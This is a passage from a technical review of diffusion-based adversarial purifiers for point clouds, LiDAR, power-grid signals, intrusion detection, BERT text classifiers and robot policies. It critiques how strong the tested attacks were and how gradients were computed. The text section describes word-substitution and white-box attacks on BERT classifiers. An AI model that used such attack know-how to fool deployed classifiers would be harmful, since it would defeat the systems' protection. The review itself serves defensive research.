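Ada3Diff's large lead over IF-Defense comes from the diffusion model. Under AOF, a fixed amount of noise raises accuracy from 47.3% to 83.6%, and choosing the amount for each cloud adds 1.8 points. With a maximum of ten steps, choosing the amount for each cloud adds less than a point on clean clouds and has no measurable benefit under PGD, AdvPC or AOF. Using ten steps for every cloud gives higher accuracy than the default version of Ada3Diff on clean clouds and under every attack with available results.

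So variable noise mainly helps by reducing the harm done by a high maximum noise level. Zhang and colleagues wanted the high maximum to protect against attackers who know about the purifier. They don't report how a ten-step version performs against such an attacker, so it isn't clear that the extra noise is worth having.

Ada3Diff helps little when points are missing from the cloud. It raises CurveNet's accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, about as much as SOR does. The gain on PointNet is larger, from 38.9% to 55.1%, but IF-Defense does equally well on that model.

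### What "adaptive attacks" means here

The Ada3Diff abstract claims an effective defence against "adaptive attacks with varying noise budgets", where "adaptive" refers to attacks of different sizes. The attackers in the table above don't know about the defence.

Zhang and colleagues ran one separate test with an attacker who knows about the purifier. They included the purifier in a 100-step PGD attack and used BPDA to approximate its gradient. Accuracy was 72.8% with Ada3Diff, 32.0% with IF-Defense and 15.5% with SOR. Ada3Diff's accuracy was 15 points lower than against ordinary PGD, whereas PointDP's fell by only about one or two points under BPDA-PGD. Knowing about the purifier therefore helped the attacker more against Ada3Diff than against PointDP, though the attack on Ada3Diff also had a larger budget.

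Zhang and colleagues concede in the supplement that this isn't the best possible adaptive attack, because the gradient is still approximate. They also don't mention averaging over noise draws, although the defence draws fresh noise in each of its four rounds. An informed attacker could also minimise the distortion score to steer the cloud towards the weakest purification. The 72.8% is therefore only an upper limit.

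### Attacks that keep the surface smooth

As the tabletop example suggests, Ada3Diff should underestimate attacks that slide points along the surface. One such attack, SI-ADV, moves each point within the plane that touches the surface there, so the shape hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues describe this attack but didn't test it.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PWAVEP*, had no official code for Ada3Diff, so they wrote their own version. They attacked four classifiers with five methods designed to be hard to see. Without a defence, the classifiers recognised less than 8% of the attacked ModelNet40 objects. The table gives accuracy with Ada3Diff, in percent.

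| Classifier | Eidos | GeoA3 | GSDA | HiT-ADV | SI-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurveNet | 88.6 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 66.4 | 73.5 |
| DGCNN | 86.8 | 78.9 | 83.8 | 65.1 | 75.7 |
| PointNet | 82.2 | 64.3 | 58.6 | 63.2 | 51.1 |
| PointNet++ | 89.0 | 80.9 | 80.3 | 75.7 | 55.6 |

SI-ADV and HiT-ADV do the most damage overall. HiT-ADV hides its changes in parts of an object that are sharply curved even before the attack. Li and colleagues suspect that the distortion estimate is inaccurate for such attacks, so the method uses the wrong amount of noise.

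That fits the geometry, but they didn't test whether accuracy recovers when every cloud gets the full 20 steps. Their version may also be weaker than the original, and they don't report its accuracy on clean clouds. On ShapeNet, another collection of computer-designed objects, it did worse than simple outlier removal against SI-ADV on all four classifiers.

A much simpler method, with no diffusion model, defended better against SI-ADV. Li and colleagues linked each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and filtered out coordinate changes that vary rapidly from one neighbour to the next. The filter kept accuracy between 68% and 79% on ModelNet40, well ahead of Ada3Diff on three classifiers and level with it on DGCNN. SI-ADV slides points along the surface, which disturbs their spacing, and the filter probably corrects this.

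### PCLD: a purifier for every layer

A classifier processes a point cloud in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into new features. In *PCLD*, Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker's change grows as it passes through the layers. PCLD therefore purifies the points before the first layer and the features before each later layer. Each purification works like PointDP's.

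PCLD doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it needs a separate diffusion model for each layer, trained on that layer's features for clean objects. DGCNN, PCT and CurveNet have four such layers, and PointNet and PointNet++ have three. Protecting all five classifiers takes 18 feature models, plus a model for the input points that the classifiers could share, whereas PointDP can protect any classifier with one model. Each PCLD model also receives a compressed description of the features it is cleaning. This description is computed from the attacked features, so the attack can distort it, as it can PointDP's latent code.

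The next table compares PointDP and PCLD on ModelNet40. Each cell gives their accuracies in percent, in that order. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, and kNN is a variant that keeps neighbouring points close together.

| Classifier | Clean | Points added | C&W | Points dropped | kNN | PGD, ℓ∞ | PGD, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGCNN | 88.2 → 89.1 | 83.1 → 84.6 | 85.8 → 86.5 | 74.6 → 75.0 | 85.3 → 85.7 | 75.1 → 76.1 | 77.4 → 79.4 |
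| PCT | 89.6 → 89.6 | 82.7 → 85.9 | 84.6 → 87.5 | 75.2 → 77.9 | 83.3 → 86.1 | 55.6 → 69.3 | 62.0 → 73.7 |
| PointNet | 88.2 → 84.8 | 82.5 → 82.4 | 85.3 → 84.4 | 71.0 → 71.0 | 85.4 → 84.0 | 70.4 → 72.1 | 33.7 → 51.9 |
| PointNet++ | 86.9 → 87.0 | 82.3 → 83.0 | 80.8 → 81.5 | 81.6 → 83.1 | 83.5 → 83.8 | 67.8 → 68.0 | 72.6 → 73.1 |
| CurveNet | 89.6 → 90.9 | 86.0 → 87.2 | 85.5 → 88.5 | 80.2 → 82.3 | 85.9 → 88.6 | 77.7 → 78.7 | 74.9 → 76.9 |

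PCLD scores higher than PointDP in 26 of the 30 attack tests. Three of the gains are 12 to 18 points, and the rest are at most 3.3 points. Gülşen and colleagues write that PCLD beats PointDP by at least 3% under every attack on PCT, but their results show gains of 2.7 to 3.0 points for three of the six attacks.

PCLD's small gains are hard to trust because of how the amount of noise was chosen. The PCLD paper tunes the number of steps separately for each classifier and each attack, which a real defender can't do, and it doesn't mention using separate data for this tuning. The tuning also favours PCLD because it has four or five numbers to adjust, while PointDP has one.

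PCLD with zero steps in every inner layer is the same as PointDP, so a thorough search over step counts should find settings that do at least as well as PointDP. On PointNet, however, PCLD did worse than PointDP under four attacks. Either the search was incomplete or random variation can shift results by about a percentage point, and many of PCLD's gains are no larger than that.

PCLD also needs far more computation. Its chosen settings against ℓ∞ PGD on PCT total 225 denoising steps, compared with ten for PointDP. Gülşen and colleagues don't report running times or describe any attack that takes the purifiers into account.

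#### An outside test of PointDP

The PCLD experiments also test PointDP independently, and some of the results are less favourable than those of Sun and colleagues. Under ℓ2 PGD, IF-Defense beat both PointDP and PCLD on all five classifiers, averaging 81% to PointDP's 64%. PointDP was slightly ahead of IF-Defense in the original tests. The attack budgets may differ, but here PointDP had the advantage of noise tuned to the attack.

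When points were missing, PointDP matched or beat IF-Defense on every classifier, although IF-Defense had seemed likely to do better. For PointNet++ and CurveNet, however, PointDP did best with zero steps, which means no purification.

### Benchmarks and newer attacks

The largest comparison of point-cloud defences leaves diffusion out of its main results. In *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran 11 attacks against eight classifiers on ModelNet40. They computed every attack on a substitute PointNet. Attacks could shift each coordinate by at most 0.16, add at most 100 points or remove at most 200. The attacker wasn't allowed to know the defence.

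Average accuracy was 67.1% without a defence, 75.2% with SOR and 78.4% with IF-Defense. The best result, 83.5%, came from combining SOR, surface reconstruction and hybrid training, which trains the classifier on clouds with shifted, added and removed points. PGD was the hardest attack, leaving IF-Defense with 29% to 46% accuracy and the combined defence with 70% to 77%.

The 79.4% figure for hybrid training alone is doubtful. For four of the eight classifiers, nine of the entries for hybrid training alone match those of IF-Defense to two decimal places, which suggests a copying error.

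Ji and colleagues argue that their benchmark's rules are realistic because attackers rarely have access to a company's model. But a benchmark with these rules can't detect gradient obfuscation or show what an informed attacker could do, so adding PointDP or Ada3Diff to it would not resolve the main doubt about those defenses.

Newer attacks have also mostly been tested against older defences. *Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attacks via Medial Axis Transform* (2025) supports its claim of "undefendable" attacks with tests against five defences: random point removal, SOR, IF-Defense, adversarial training and DUP-Net, which removes outliers and then adds points. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) uses a diffusion model to build the attack and reports strong results against SOR and random point removal. Neither result shows whether the attack would survive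 a diffusion purifier.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *APC*, present a purifier that doesn't use diffusion. A small network uses each point and its surroundings to predict a correction to the point's position. It was trained on pairs of clean and attacked clouds. It has 0.2 million parameters, 7% of PointNet's size, and runs once per cloud. Over 11 attacks on ModelNet40, average accuracy was 83% to 85% on three classifiers, two to four points above IF-Defense. A network this small is easy to differentiate, so an informed attacker could include it in the attack with little extra computation.

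Their comparison includes SI-ADV but no diffusion purifier. On PointNet, SI-ADV reduced undefended accuracy to zero, as it had for Li and colleagues. IF-Defense restored accuracy to 82%, compared with 51% for Ada3Diff in the earlier test. The attack settings may differ, but IF-Defense spaces points evenly, which should directly undo an attack that slides them along the surface.

Neither the Ada3Diff nor the PCLD experiments include certified accuracy, which would settle some of these doubts. According to Jung and colleagues, randomised smoothing for point clouds takes 100 to 10,000 classifier runs per object, plus extra training. Ada3Diff took 2.8 seconds for 20 denoising steps on an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti. At that speed, 10,000 consecutive runs would take almost eight hours. AudioPure avoided this problem by removing the noise in one step, which might also work for point clouds.

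### Real scans

These accuracies for PointDP, Ada3Diff and PCLD were all measured on single, computer-designed objects whose points cover the whole surface. A laser scanner captures only the sides that face it, and its measurement errors would raise Ada3Diff's distortion score even without an attack.

Jung and colleagues also tested on ScanObjectNN, a dataset of scanned real objects. Versions of their purifier trained on a single attack averaged 73.0% against other attacks on this dataset, compared with 74.8% on ModelNet40. So a learned purifier can work on scans too, at least when its training includes them.

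Whole street scenes are harder to purify than single objects because LiDAR, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use, produces far more points, and they become sparse with distance. *Diffusion Models-Based Purification for Common Corruptions on Robust 3D Object Detection* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents LiDARPure, which divides the scene into small boxes called voxels and runs the diffusion process on those. Features of the scene guide the denoising, much as the latent code does in PointDP.

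LiDARPure was built for 19 kinds of ordinary damage, such as fog, snow and lost points. Cai and colleagues report that it improves detectors' average precision, a standard measure of how reliably they find objects, by about 20%. They also found that training a detector on simulated snow, rain or fog helped in the same weather but could make the detector worse in other conditions. A purifier that handles all 19 kinds avoids that problem. However, none of this damage is designed to exploit the purifier's weaknesses, so the results don't show how well LiDARPure would work against an attacker.

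The same group addressed deliberate attacks in *LiDAR-SPD* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which projects the scan onto a sphere before applying diffusion. Adding noise without denoising would be a useful control for both methods. In speaker verification, it matched the full purifier when the attacker ignored the defence. *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors* (2022) had already included Gaussian noise among its nine defences.

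Speed is a bigger obstacle in driving than in object recognition. A LiDAR sensor typically completes about ten scans a second, while Ada3Diff takes seconds to process 1,024 points. In *Robust Single-Stage Fully Sparse 3D Object Detection via Detachable Latent Diffusion*, Qu, Mei and colleagues also cite repeated denoising steps as a drawback of existing diffusion methods for detection.

Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation*, consider diffusion too demanding for a car's computer and use a small five-stage network instead. It cleans a range image, in which each pixel records a distance, before a second network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. The cleaning network has 0.05 million parameters, and the labelling network has 4 million.

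They measured intersection over union (IoU), which is 1 when the predicted and true regions coincide. On SemanticKITTI, a set of real driving scans, a medium-strength attack lowered the IoU from 0.647 to 0.469, and purification raised it to 0.593. On SemanticPOSS, recorded on a campus, the IoU fell from 0.527 to 0.365 and recovered to 0.460. Purification recovered 70% of the loss on SemanticKITTI and 59% on SemanticPOSS. The purifier beat a larger one based on a different kind of generative model. However, they didn't test a diffusion purifier, and the attack targeted only the labelling network.

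They also ran the system on a car during a 20-minute city drive. Purification raised the IoU under attack from 0.361 to 0.437 at the middle of three attack strengths. The scans had no hand-made labels, so they used the labelling network's output on clean data as the correct answer. This makes the clean IoU exactly 1, so purification recovered only 11% to 18% of the IoU lost to the attacks.

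## Power-grid signals, network traffic, text and control inputs

Gaussian noise suits measurements that can take any value in a range, such as air pressure or the position of a point. Readings from power lines and robot joints are also of this kind, so a purifier can treat them much like sound. But network records and sentences contain categories, whole numbers and words, which noise can turn into impossible values.

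### Power-grid signals

Grid operators monitor transmission lines with phasor measurement units (PMUs), sensors that report voltage and current. *Adversarial Purification for Data-Driven Power System Event Classifiers with Diffusion Models* (Cheng, Yamashita and colleagues, 2023) defends a neural network that uses PMU readings to recognise voltage events, frequency events and oscillations. The data came from 41 PMUs in the western United States, each reporting 30 times a second. Each example covers 12 seconds and gives active power, reactive power, voltage and frequency for every sensor, for a total of 360 × 41 × 4 = 59,040 numbers.

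This purifier is most similar to AudioPure's waveform version. The added noise resembles measurement error in every sensor at once. Sensors on the same grid normally report almost the same frequency, so independent noise makes their readings differ unrealistically. The denoiser processes all the sensors together, so it has the information to restore the agreement.

The main change was to make purification faster. The diffusion model has only 20 steps, and the purifier adds four steps of noise. It then removes the noise with a denoising diffusion implicit model (DDIM), a sampling method that can skip steps and, as used here, adds no fresh noise. DDIM needs three runs of the network instead of four, so most of the speed comes from the short schedule.

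With 40 sensors, the purifier takes 18 milliseconds per measurement, and with 160 it takes 34. A new measurement arrives every 33 milliseconds, so the purifier can keep up with 120 sensors but falls slightly behind with 160.

The table gives F1 scores in percent. An F1 score combines the share of events of each type that the classifier detects with the share of those detections that are correct. FGSM is a one-step version of PGD, and DeepFool searches for the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. Singular value decomposition (SVD) keeps only the strongest patterns in the readings.

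| Defence | Clean | FGSM | PGD | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7 | 51.3 | 38.1 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 8.5 |
| Low-pass filter | 96.4 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 92.7 | 94.1 | 42.4 |
| Event decomposition | 96.7 | 63.2 | 58.0 | 94.4 | 96.2 | 38.2 |
| SVD | 95.0 | 82.6 | 83.8 | 92.8 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Diffusion purifier | 96.1 | 92.7 | 92.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 91.4 |

The diffusion purifier keeps the F1 score above 91% under every attack tested and lowers performance only slightly on clean data. Cheng and colleagues chose its settings on separate validation data, which makes the results more trustworthy than those of purifiers tuned on the test set. However, the test set has only about 490 examples, so the smaller differences between defences could be due to chance.

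It is unclear how strong the attacks were. The paper describes the budget of 0.05 as a limit on the ℓ2 norm, but its FGSM attack changes every number by 0.05, which gives an ℓ2 norm of 0.05 · √59,040, or about 12. PGD and BIM supposedly differ only in their starting points, yet the low-pass filter works far better against BIM, so the two attacks may not have had the same effective budget. The purifier's noise has a standard deviation of 0.08, which is 1.6 times the budget if 0.05 is the limit for each number.

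Cheng and colleagues computed all five attacks on the classifier alone. An adaptive attack would be fairly easy to build, because it would need gradients through only three network runs and the only randomness is the noise added at the start.

They also give a proof that purification brings an attacked signal closer to the clean one when both receive the same noise. The forward process multiplies the distance between them by √ᾱ, which is 0.997 after four steps, so it removes only 0.3% of the attacker's change and leaves the rest to the denoiser. The proof assumes that the denoiser's error barely changes under attack, which amounts to assuming that it treats nearly all of the attacker's change as noise. An adaptive attacker would look for changes that break this assumption.

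### Network traffic

An intrusion detector classifies each network connection as benign or malicious from a row of features, such as the protocol, the duration and the number of bytes sent. Merzouk, Beurier and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification for Intrusion Detection*, put a diffusion purifier in front of such a detector and tested it on the public datasets NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15. They replaced the usual image network with a fully connected one, which suits a table because neighbouring columns have no special relationship.

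#### How noise produces an impossible record

Suppose a record stores the protocol as three numbers, one each for TCP, UDP and ICMP, so that a TCP connection is (1, 0, 0). With a standard noise schedule, the purifier worked best on NSL-KDD when the noise had a variance of 0.033, which is a standard deviation of 0.18. If the three random draws are −0.6, 1.1 and −0.4, the forward process turns the TCP connection into

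(0.87, 0.20, −0.07)

No real connection is mostly TCP, partly UDP and a negative amount of ICMP.

Noise also makes features inconsistent with each other. If a computer sends 10 packets with an average size of 100 bytes, the total has to be 1,000 bytes. Noise might change these figures to 10.4 packets, 104 bytes and 960 bytes. A connection can't contain 10.4 packets, and 10.4 times 104 is about 1,082, not 960.

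The reverse process pulls a record back towards realistic values but doesn't guarantee that the result is exactly valid. A purifier could make it valid by setting the largest protocol number to 1 and the others to 0, rounding the packet count and recalculating the total. Merzouk and colleagues don't describe such a step or say how they encode categories, so their method seems to ignore the problem. This does little direct harm, because the detector accepts any numbers and nobody has to send the purified record over a network.

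The attacks have the same flaw, and it matters more there. With a budget of 0.03, FGSM could change the TCP record to (0.97, 0.03, 0.03), which no attacker can send. Rounding alone would undo this change, without a diffusion model. A real attacker would have to switch to UDP, pad the packets or change their timing. Switching protocols changes two of the numbers by 1, more than five times the standard deviation of the noise, so the noise wouldn't hide it.

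Merzouk and colleagues call their test a worst case because the attacker can change every feature, and they recommend a realistic threat model for real systems. But the attack budget rules out large changes to a few features, which may be the only changes a real attacker can make. The results may therefore be a poor guide to whether real attacks would be more or less effective.

#### Results

In one test, FGSM reduced the detector's accuracy from 86% to 2%. Purification raised it to 78% but lowered accuracy on clean records to 80%. The next table gives the best accuracy (%) after purification for five attacks. JSMA concentrates its changes on the features that most affect the detector's answer.

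| Attack | UNSW-NB15 | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.3 | 80.4 |
| JSMA | 80.2 | 79.8 |
| BIM | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| FGSM | 77.9 | 78.4 |
| Carlini and Wagner | 73.9 | 75.8 |

These figures are somewhat too high because Merzouk and colleagues chose the number of steps separately for each attack, using the attacked test records. On UNSW-NB15, the best number was 17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack and about 46 for FGSM, but a defender would have to choose one number in advance. Merzouk and colleagues also computed the attacks before purification and didn't compare the purifier with any other defence, not even rounding or adding noise without denoising.

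They also conclude that the best noise variance approaches the size of the attack, since both were near 0.03. But a variance can't be compared directly with the size of a change, and the corresponding standard deviations, 0.16 and 0.18, are five to six times the attack's 0.03. Their results with another schedule don't fit the conclusion either. When every step added a variance of 0.0001, the purifier did about as well as with any other schedule, or better, and the best total variances were only 0.0043 on UNSW-NB15 and 0.0023 on NSL-KDD.

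Purification still seems to be at an early stage in this field. The survey *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (July 2026) calls it "a potential direction". *NetDiffuser* (2026) uses diffusion models to generate more natural-looking attacks, which are harder for a filter to detect.

### Text

A language model represents text as tokens, which are numbered entries in a fixed vocabulary. Adding noise to these numbers would be meaningless, because neighbouring numbers often stand for unrelated words. One alternative is to hide some words and have a model fill them in. *DiffuseDef* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) instead adds noise to the hidden state, the lists of numbers that a language model computes from the tokens.

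DiffuseDef protects text classifiers built on BERT, a widely used language model. BERT turns the text into a hidden state, and a small classifier uses this to choose a label. DiffuseDef places a diffusion model with a single transformer layer between BERT and the classifier. A hidden state can take any values, and DiffuseDef never has to turn it back into words, so it avoids the problem of impossible tokens.

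The drawback is that the attacked words have already influenced the entire hidden state before DiffuseDef adds any noise. PCLD, the point-cloud defence, also purifies features inside a network, but does so before every layer. DiffuseDef purifies only BERT's final output, which takes less compute.

DiffuseDef makes ten copies of the hidden state and adds one step of noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.01. It then runs five denoising steps on each copy and averages the results, so it removes more noise than it adds. Li and colleagues treat the hidden state as already partway through the reverse process, with the attacker's change taking the place of the missing noise.

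Li and colleagues give the example of a news item about Manchester United apologising to Liverpool. The attacker changes "Manchester United" to "Manchester Nations", and the classifier switches its label from sports to world news. With three or more denoising steps, the label returns to sports. When they converted the hidden state back into words, "united" had reappeared after five steps. Some ordinary words had turned into "the", even when the original text was clean, but the football names remained.

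The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, of a classifier trained with FreeLB++, a form of adversarial training, without and then with DiffuseDef. AG News contains news items, IMDB contains film reviews, and QNLI contains pairs of questions and sentences, labelled by whether the sentence answers the question.

| Attack | AG News | IMDB | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 → 94.8 | 94.3 → 94.4 | 90.3 → 90.3 |
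| TextFooler (black-box) | 54.7 → 84.5 | 44.2 → 82.1 | 45.6 → 66.7 |
| TextBugger (black-box) | 56.5 → 86.0 | 39.6 → 83.0 | 40.2 → 65.3 |
| BERT-Attack (black-box) | 44.6 → 84.6 | 40.6 → 84.0 | 30.5 → 64.4 |
| T-PGD (white-box) | 19.6 → 59.4 | 15.5 → 50.3 | – |
| SemAttack (white-box) | 58.2 → 68.1 | 3.4 → 28.2 | – |

The black-box attacks first remove or mask words one at a time to find which ones affect the prediction most. They then try replacements until the label changes, within limits on how many words they can alter and how far the meaning can shift. The attacker queries the complete system, including DiffuseDef, so these tests account for the defence more than the power-grid and network-traffic tests do.

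Even so, part of the gain may come from making it harder for the attack to find which words to change. With DiffuseDef, accuracy on AG News rose by 30 to 40 points, but the attacked hidden states were only about 15% closer to the clean ones than without it. Li and colleagues also found that single words had less effect on the prediction, which makes it harder to choose one to attack. On AG News, TextFooler needed 877 queries on average, up from 426. An attacker could reduce the effect of the randomness by repeating each query and averaging the scores, but the tests don't include this.

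The white-box results support that suspicion. On film reviews, accuracy under SemAttack was 28%, compared with at least 82% under the black-box attacks. The paper doesn't mention EOT, which averages gradients over many noise draws and might lower the white-box figures further.

Denoising clearly contributes to this defence. When Li and colleagues kept the noise and the averaging but removed the denoiser, accuracy under TextFooler on AG News fell from 84.5% to 57.1%, close to the 54.7% without DiffuseDef. When they kept the denoiser but used a single noisy copy, accuracy fell to 64.2%. A single noisy copy may cause a mistake by chance, and an attacker who makes hundreds of queries needs only one.

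DiffuseDef needs almost six times as much computation as BERT alone, or about twice as much with one denoising step. Two other defences need ten times as much as BERT alone because they run the whole model on ten copies of the text.

### Control inputs

A reinforcement-learning policy chooses a robot's actions from its sensor readings. In offline reinforcement learning, the policy learns from recordings without trying out actions, so the usual forms of adversarial training don't directly apply. *DMBP* (Yang and Xu, 2024) introduced a purifier for such policies and tested it on simulated robots that hop, walk or run.

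Gaussian noise is a natural model of sensor error, but a robot's successive readings are related. If a knee is at 30 degrees and turning at 100 degrees per second, it should be at about 31 degrees a hundredth of a second later. A reading of 36 degrees may be within the knee's normal range, but it doesn't fit the knee's previous angle and speed.

DMBP gives its denoiser the robot's last action and its own estimates of earlier states. Unlike DAP and PointDP, it doesn't have to compute this information from the input it is cleaning. But the earlier estimates also came from attacked readings, so a persistent attacker could gradually make them less accurate.

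DMBP starts by multiplying the reading by √ᾱ, as the forward process would, but adds no noise at this step. It treats the sensor error or attack as the noise, so the attacker's change reaches the denoiser intact, as it may in DAP. DMBP then runs the reverse process 50 times in parallel and averages the results.

Errors can accumulate because each estimate becomes an input to the next. Ordinary diffusion training would show the network only true past states, which it won't have in use. Yang and Xu therefore train it on short sequences in which its own estimates gradually replace the true states. The loss adds up the noise-prediction errors over the sequence:

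loss = Σ ‖predicted noise(reading, last action, earlier estimates) − true noise‖²

In tests on the hopping robot, training on one state at a time made the policy perform worse as training continued. Training on sequences of six states fixed this, and longer sequences didn't help further.

The table gives results for Diffusion QL, one of the five policies tested. A score of about 0 means random behaviour and 100 means expert behaviour. The "mixed" recordings come from a policy that was still learning. Each pair gives the score without DMBP, then the score with it. The noise size is the standard deviation in the Gaussian column and the largest change to any reading in the two attack columns.

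| Robot and recordings | Noise size | No noise | Gaussian noise | Action attack | Value attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0.05 | 92.9 | 4.8 → 75.2 | 4.3 → 62.9 | 8.0 → 71.1 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 0.10 | 47.7 | 30.1 → 45.6 | 22.3 → 34.5 | 37.0 → 38.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 0.05 | 104.9 | 38.2 → 84.8 | 36.8 → 37.1 | 66.7 → 59.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 0.10 | 95.7 | 25.9 → 85.9 | 9.9 → 38.3 | 51.2 → 62.5 |
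| Walker2d, expert | 0.10 | 109.6 | 93.3 → 109.1 | 36.6 → 88.2 | 101.1 → 102.4 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 0.15 | 93.1 | 19.2 → 91.3 | 7.2 → 66.1 | 47.2 → 68.0 |

The action attack is designed to change the robot's action as much as possible, and the value attack searches for the reading with the worst predicted outcome. Across all five policies, DMBP improved the average score in 57 of 60 comparisons under these attacks. But it handles random noise better than deliberate attacks. On Hopper with expert recordings, it more than doubles the score under Gaussian noise but gives no useful improvement against either attack.

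The attacker accounts for DMBP by running 20 random changes through it and keeping the one with the worst result. This is a weak search. HalfCheetah and Walker2d each have 17 readings, so moving every reading by the full amount in either direction gives 2¹⁷, or 131,072, combinations, and 20 random tries will almost certainly miss the worst one. An attack that followed gradients through the denoiser, or planned several moves ahead to corrupt the past estimates, would be much stronger.

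DMBP can also fill in missing readings, which PointDP couldn't do for missing points. When Yang and Xu hid one to five readings at a time, policies trained on mixed recordings lost little performance.

*Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (2025) reports that DMBP needs its number of diffusion steps set by hand for each type and size of noise, and that it does poorly without knowing the true starting state. *ADG* (2025) points out that DMBP assumes clean training data, so it can't repair recordings that were already corrupted.

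Diffusion purifiers can also clean the screen images that game-playing policies use. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), a diffusion model brought true and attacked states closer together at all three attack budgets tested. But one version of the method performed worse in Pong under a stronger attack and under large changes.

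## How strong the attacks were

AudioPure and PointDP are based on DiffPure's design and were evaluated with its test, which uses the adjoint method to compute gradients. Since 2023, several groups have attacked DiffPure again with better gradients, reducing its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 70% to below 50%, and to about 20% when the attacker gets several tries. This work was all on images, but it shows which of the published results for sound, shapes and other data are likely to be too high.

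### Why adjoint gradients can be wrong

A purifier produces its output in a finite number of steps. The exact gradient comes from applying the chain rule to each step at the values the purifier computed. The adjoint method reconstructs those values from the output instead of storing them, and this reconstruction is exact only if the steps are infinitely small.

A single step is enough to see the problem. Suppose the step turns x into x + h · x², where h is the step size. Its derivative is 1 + 2hx. With x = 1 and h = 0.5, the output is 1.5 and the derivative is 2. A simple adjoint solver has only the output, so it uses 1.5 in place of 1:

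1 + 2 · 0.5 · 1.5 = 2.5

The solver also reconstructs the input as 1.5 − 0.5 · 1.5² = 0.375 instead of 1, and would carry this error into the next step. With h = 0.05, the true derivative is 1.100 and the solver gets 1.105. DiffPure takes about 100 steps and runs a large neural network at each one, so even small errors can build up.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with what they call a surrogate process. The defended system still runs all its denoising steps, but the attacker computes gradients through a purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so ordinary backpropagation fits in memory. The resulting gradient only approximates that of the full purifier, but switching PGD from adjoint to surrogate gradients lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. Lee and Kim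 ran 200 iterations on 512 images and averaged each gradient over 20 random draws.

Another replacement is gradient checkpointing, which gives the exact gradient. The attacker stores the purifier's state after every step but discards the network's internal calculations. The attacker then works backward through the steps, rerunning each one from its stored state and backpropagating through it. This takes extra computing time but little memory. With this method and PGD, *ADBM* measured 45.83% for DiffPure.

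Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in every earlier checkpointing implementation they examined. In one case, a software library rounded the time values, so the rerun gave the network slightly different values from the original run. After fixing these problems, they reduced DiffPure's accuracy to 48.05% in only ten attack steps. An earlier attack that also used checkpointing had reduced it to 62.11%.

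Three ways of computing the gradient put DiffPure's robust accuracy between about 46% and 48%, so the adjoint result is the outlier. The tests didn't all use the same classifier, but that matters less than the gradient method. With a larger classifier, DiffPure's robust accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack was 51.13%.

The new figures also reverse the original comparison with adversarial training. Under PGD, the best adversarially trained network of the same size kept 66.01% accuracy in Lee and Kim's tests, about 19 points more than DiffPure. Adding a purifier to an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy, in one case from 69.03% to 58.24%.

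### Why one random run isn't enough

Most tests of purifiers run each attacked input through the defence once and check the answer. A random defence may give a different answer next time, and an attacker may be able to try again. Suppose a defence is right 80% of the time on an attacked input. If the tries are independent, the chance that it's right ten times in a row is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11%. An attacker who needs only one success would get it 89% of the time.

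Running a randomised defence once on each attacked input doesn't show whether it fails on the same inputs every time. AudioPure's 84% accuracy under PGD could therefore mean that anywhere from 17% to 84% of the clips would be classified correctly in all ten runs if the test were repeated ten times. The figure would be 84% if the same clips failed every time, and 17% if each clip had an independent 84% chance of being classified correctly in each run.

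In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues attacked DiffPure and left it with 42.54% accuracy, averaged over ten runs. Only 22.66% of the images were classified correctly in all ten runs, and on 46.3% the attack worked in some runs and failed in others. If every image had the same 42.54% chance of being classified correctly in each run, almost none would be correct in all ten, so DiffPure is much more reliable on some images than on others.

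Part of the drop comes from requiring a correct answer in all ten runs. Without any attack, DiffPure classified 90.98% of images correctly on average, but only 76.56% correctly in all ten runs. A ten-run score under attack should therefore be compared with a ten-run score on clean images.

Wang and colleagues also changed how the attacker uses the random runs. EOT averages the gradients from all the runs. If one run's gradient points toward making a pixel brighter and another's toward making it darker, the average may be close to zero and the attack makes no progress. DiffHammer estimates which runs share a weakness and gives their gradients more weight.

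Kassis and colleagues doubt that specialised attacks are necessary. With their corrected gradients, DiffHammer did about as well as an ordinary attack against DiffPure and worse than one against GDMP, a purifier that steers its output to stay close to the input. The extra objectives in *DiffAttack* didn't help consistently either. This suggests that someone testing an audio or point-cloud purifier should get the gradients right before trying a specialised attack.

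The next table shows how much DiffPure's results on CIFAR-10 depend on how they are scored. Except in the last row, the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 out of 255.

| Test | Attack and gradients | How the runs count | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, adjoint | One run | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim | PGD, surrogate | One run | 46.84 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing | One run | 48.05 |
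| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | Average of ten | 42.54 |
| Wang and colleagues | DiffHammer | All ten must be right | 22.66 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing | All ten must be right | 17.19 |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected checkpointing | Majority of ten | 39.45 |
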